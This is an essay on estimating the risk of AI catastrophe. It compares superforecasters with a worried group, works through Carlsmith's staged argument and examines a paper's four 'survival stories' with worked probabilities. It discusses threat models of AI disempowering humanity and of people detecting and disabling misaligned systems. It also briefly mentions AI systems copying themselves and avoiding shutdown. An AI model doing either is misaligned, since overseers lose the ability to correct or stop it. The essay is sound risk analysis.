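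The two groups agreed closely on one early step: both expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. If that step is necessary for catastrophe, dividing each group's final estimate by its estimate for the step gives the chance of catastrophe after powerful AI arrives, which is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. These figures are only approximate because they are ratios of medians, but they imply that almost all of the disagreement is about what happens after powerful AI arrives. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also differed most about the later stages.

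Differences over timing explain part of the disagreement between the two groups. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the worried group's was 2045. The groups gave similar chances of AI causing extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years: 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group.

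The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. So the group with the highest estimates was the one that trusted many-step reasoning more, which is the reverse of what the debate about long chains might suggest. But someone who finds each step of an argument convincing may accept the whole argument without multiplying the steps' probabilities.

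One reader suggested that the worried group needed long arguments because history seemed to favour the sceptics, who can point out that no technology has ever wiped out humanity. Anyone who expects that to change has to explain how it would happen. Another reader noticed that the worried group began its summary of its own position by claiming that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, so it saw survival as the outcome that depends on a long chain of steps. The sceptics left this point out when they summarised the worried group's position.

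### Survival stories

Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, discusses a paper by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that estimates the risk by way of the paths on which humanity might survive. The paper examines an argument with two premises: that AI will become extremely powerful, and that if it does, it will destroy humanity. Against these premises it sets four "survival stories", any one of which would stop this from happening:

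- Scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the necessary research.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such goals.

AI destroys humanity only if all four stories fail. Write F₁ to F₄ for the four failures. The risk is then

P(F₁) × P(F₂|F₁) × P(F₃|F₁,F₂) × P(F₄|F₁,F₂,F₃)

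If each story has a 50% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is about 6%. At 90% each, it is 0.01%, and at 10% each, it is 66%.

Like Carlsmith's argument, this one multiplies probabilities to get the chance of catastrophe, so it isn't the survival chain that Soares asked for, even though it is built from survival stories. The stories are roughly ways that Carlsmith's stages could fail. A scientific obstacle, for example, would stop his timelines stage. Adding a fifth survival story could only lower the estimate, so someone who suspects that long chains understate the risk should suspect this one too. But if Cappelen and colleagues have missed a way to survive, their chain overstates the risk.

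Starting from survival changes what the reader thinks about. Support theory predicts that listing ways to survive will make survival seem more likely. But most of the philosophers' paper argues against the four survival stories, which probably makes survival seem less likely to readers.

A single cause could also make several stories fail at once. In a race between countries, for instance, governments might refuse to ban the research and also neglect to monitor the systems. Cappelen and colleagues argue that the difficulties facing each story are independent of those facing the others, but that may be true only of their arguments and not of the events that would make the stories fail.

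Svarc's main criticism shows how a short argument can leave steps unstated. Cappelen and colleagues say that AI systems will have goals that conflict with some humans' goals, and will seek power as a means to almost any goal. Svarc answers that nation-states do the same, and that conflict alone is not a reason to expect them to destroy humanity. Seeking some power also differs from seeking so much that humanity is destroyed despite people's efforts to prevent it.

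Suppose a reader thinks conflict is 90% likely and also gives a 90% chance that conflict would lead to destruction, which puts the overall risk at 81%. If the steps from conflict to destruction together have only a 30% chance, the right figure is 27%. Carlsmith had warned that a short argument can mislead in this way.

The philosophers' estimates also can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's. They cover the next few thousand years instead of the period to 2070, and count a drastic fall in population or a loss of human control as the destruction of humanity.

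### What new evidence does to the stages

By 2026, companies were competing to build AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, which is evidence for Carlsmith's timelines and incentives stages. Readers disagree about whether the incentives stage is already certain. One argued that it is met on any sensible definition and offered to bet on it. Another agreed that people would pay over $50 billion for such a system, but gave the stage a probability of only 90% to 95%, because some other kind of AI might be more useful by the time anyone can build systems that fit Carlsmith's description.

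Settling these two stages would do little to resolve the larger disagreement. If both stages were certain and the later estimates stayed the same, Carlsmith's 2021 figure would rise from 5% to 10%, the superforecasters' product from 0.2% to 0.3%, and Soares's from 69% to 81%.

The later estimates might also need to change, even if they were right when people made them. A conditional probability averages over all the ways its condition could come true, and how soon powerful AI arrives may matter. Carlsmith put alignment difficulty at 40%, allowing for the progress researchers might make in fifty years. Suppose he thought that powerful AI, if it came by 2070, had a one-in-four chance of coming early, and that he would put alignment difficulty at 64% in that case and 32% otherwise. The weighted average is 40%. If powerful AI does come early, the right figure is 64%, and with the first two stages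 certain, the total becomes 16% instead of 10%.

Carlsmith's estimates for the stages date from 2021 and the superforecasters' from May 2023, so they don't show how forecasters have responded since. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities, such as AI systems copying themselves and avoiding shutdown, would change their minds more than theory had. The study's worried group would become less worried if evaluators found no such abilities by 2030. Even so, answering one of the best questions the groups found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

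New estimates from the same forecasters could test Yudkowsky's claim that people adjust too little for surprises they only imagine. If they sharply raised their estimates for later stages after an earlier one happened, and nothing else had changed, their original conditional estimates were probably too low. The superforecasters had already given timelines 80% and incentives 90%, so seeing both come true would hardly surprise them. They gave high-impact failures only 25%, so a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI would be a much better test of whether they should have given disempowerment more than 5%.
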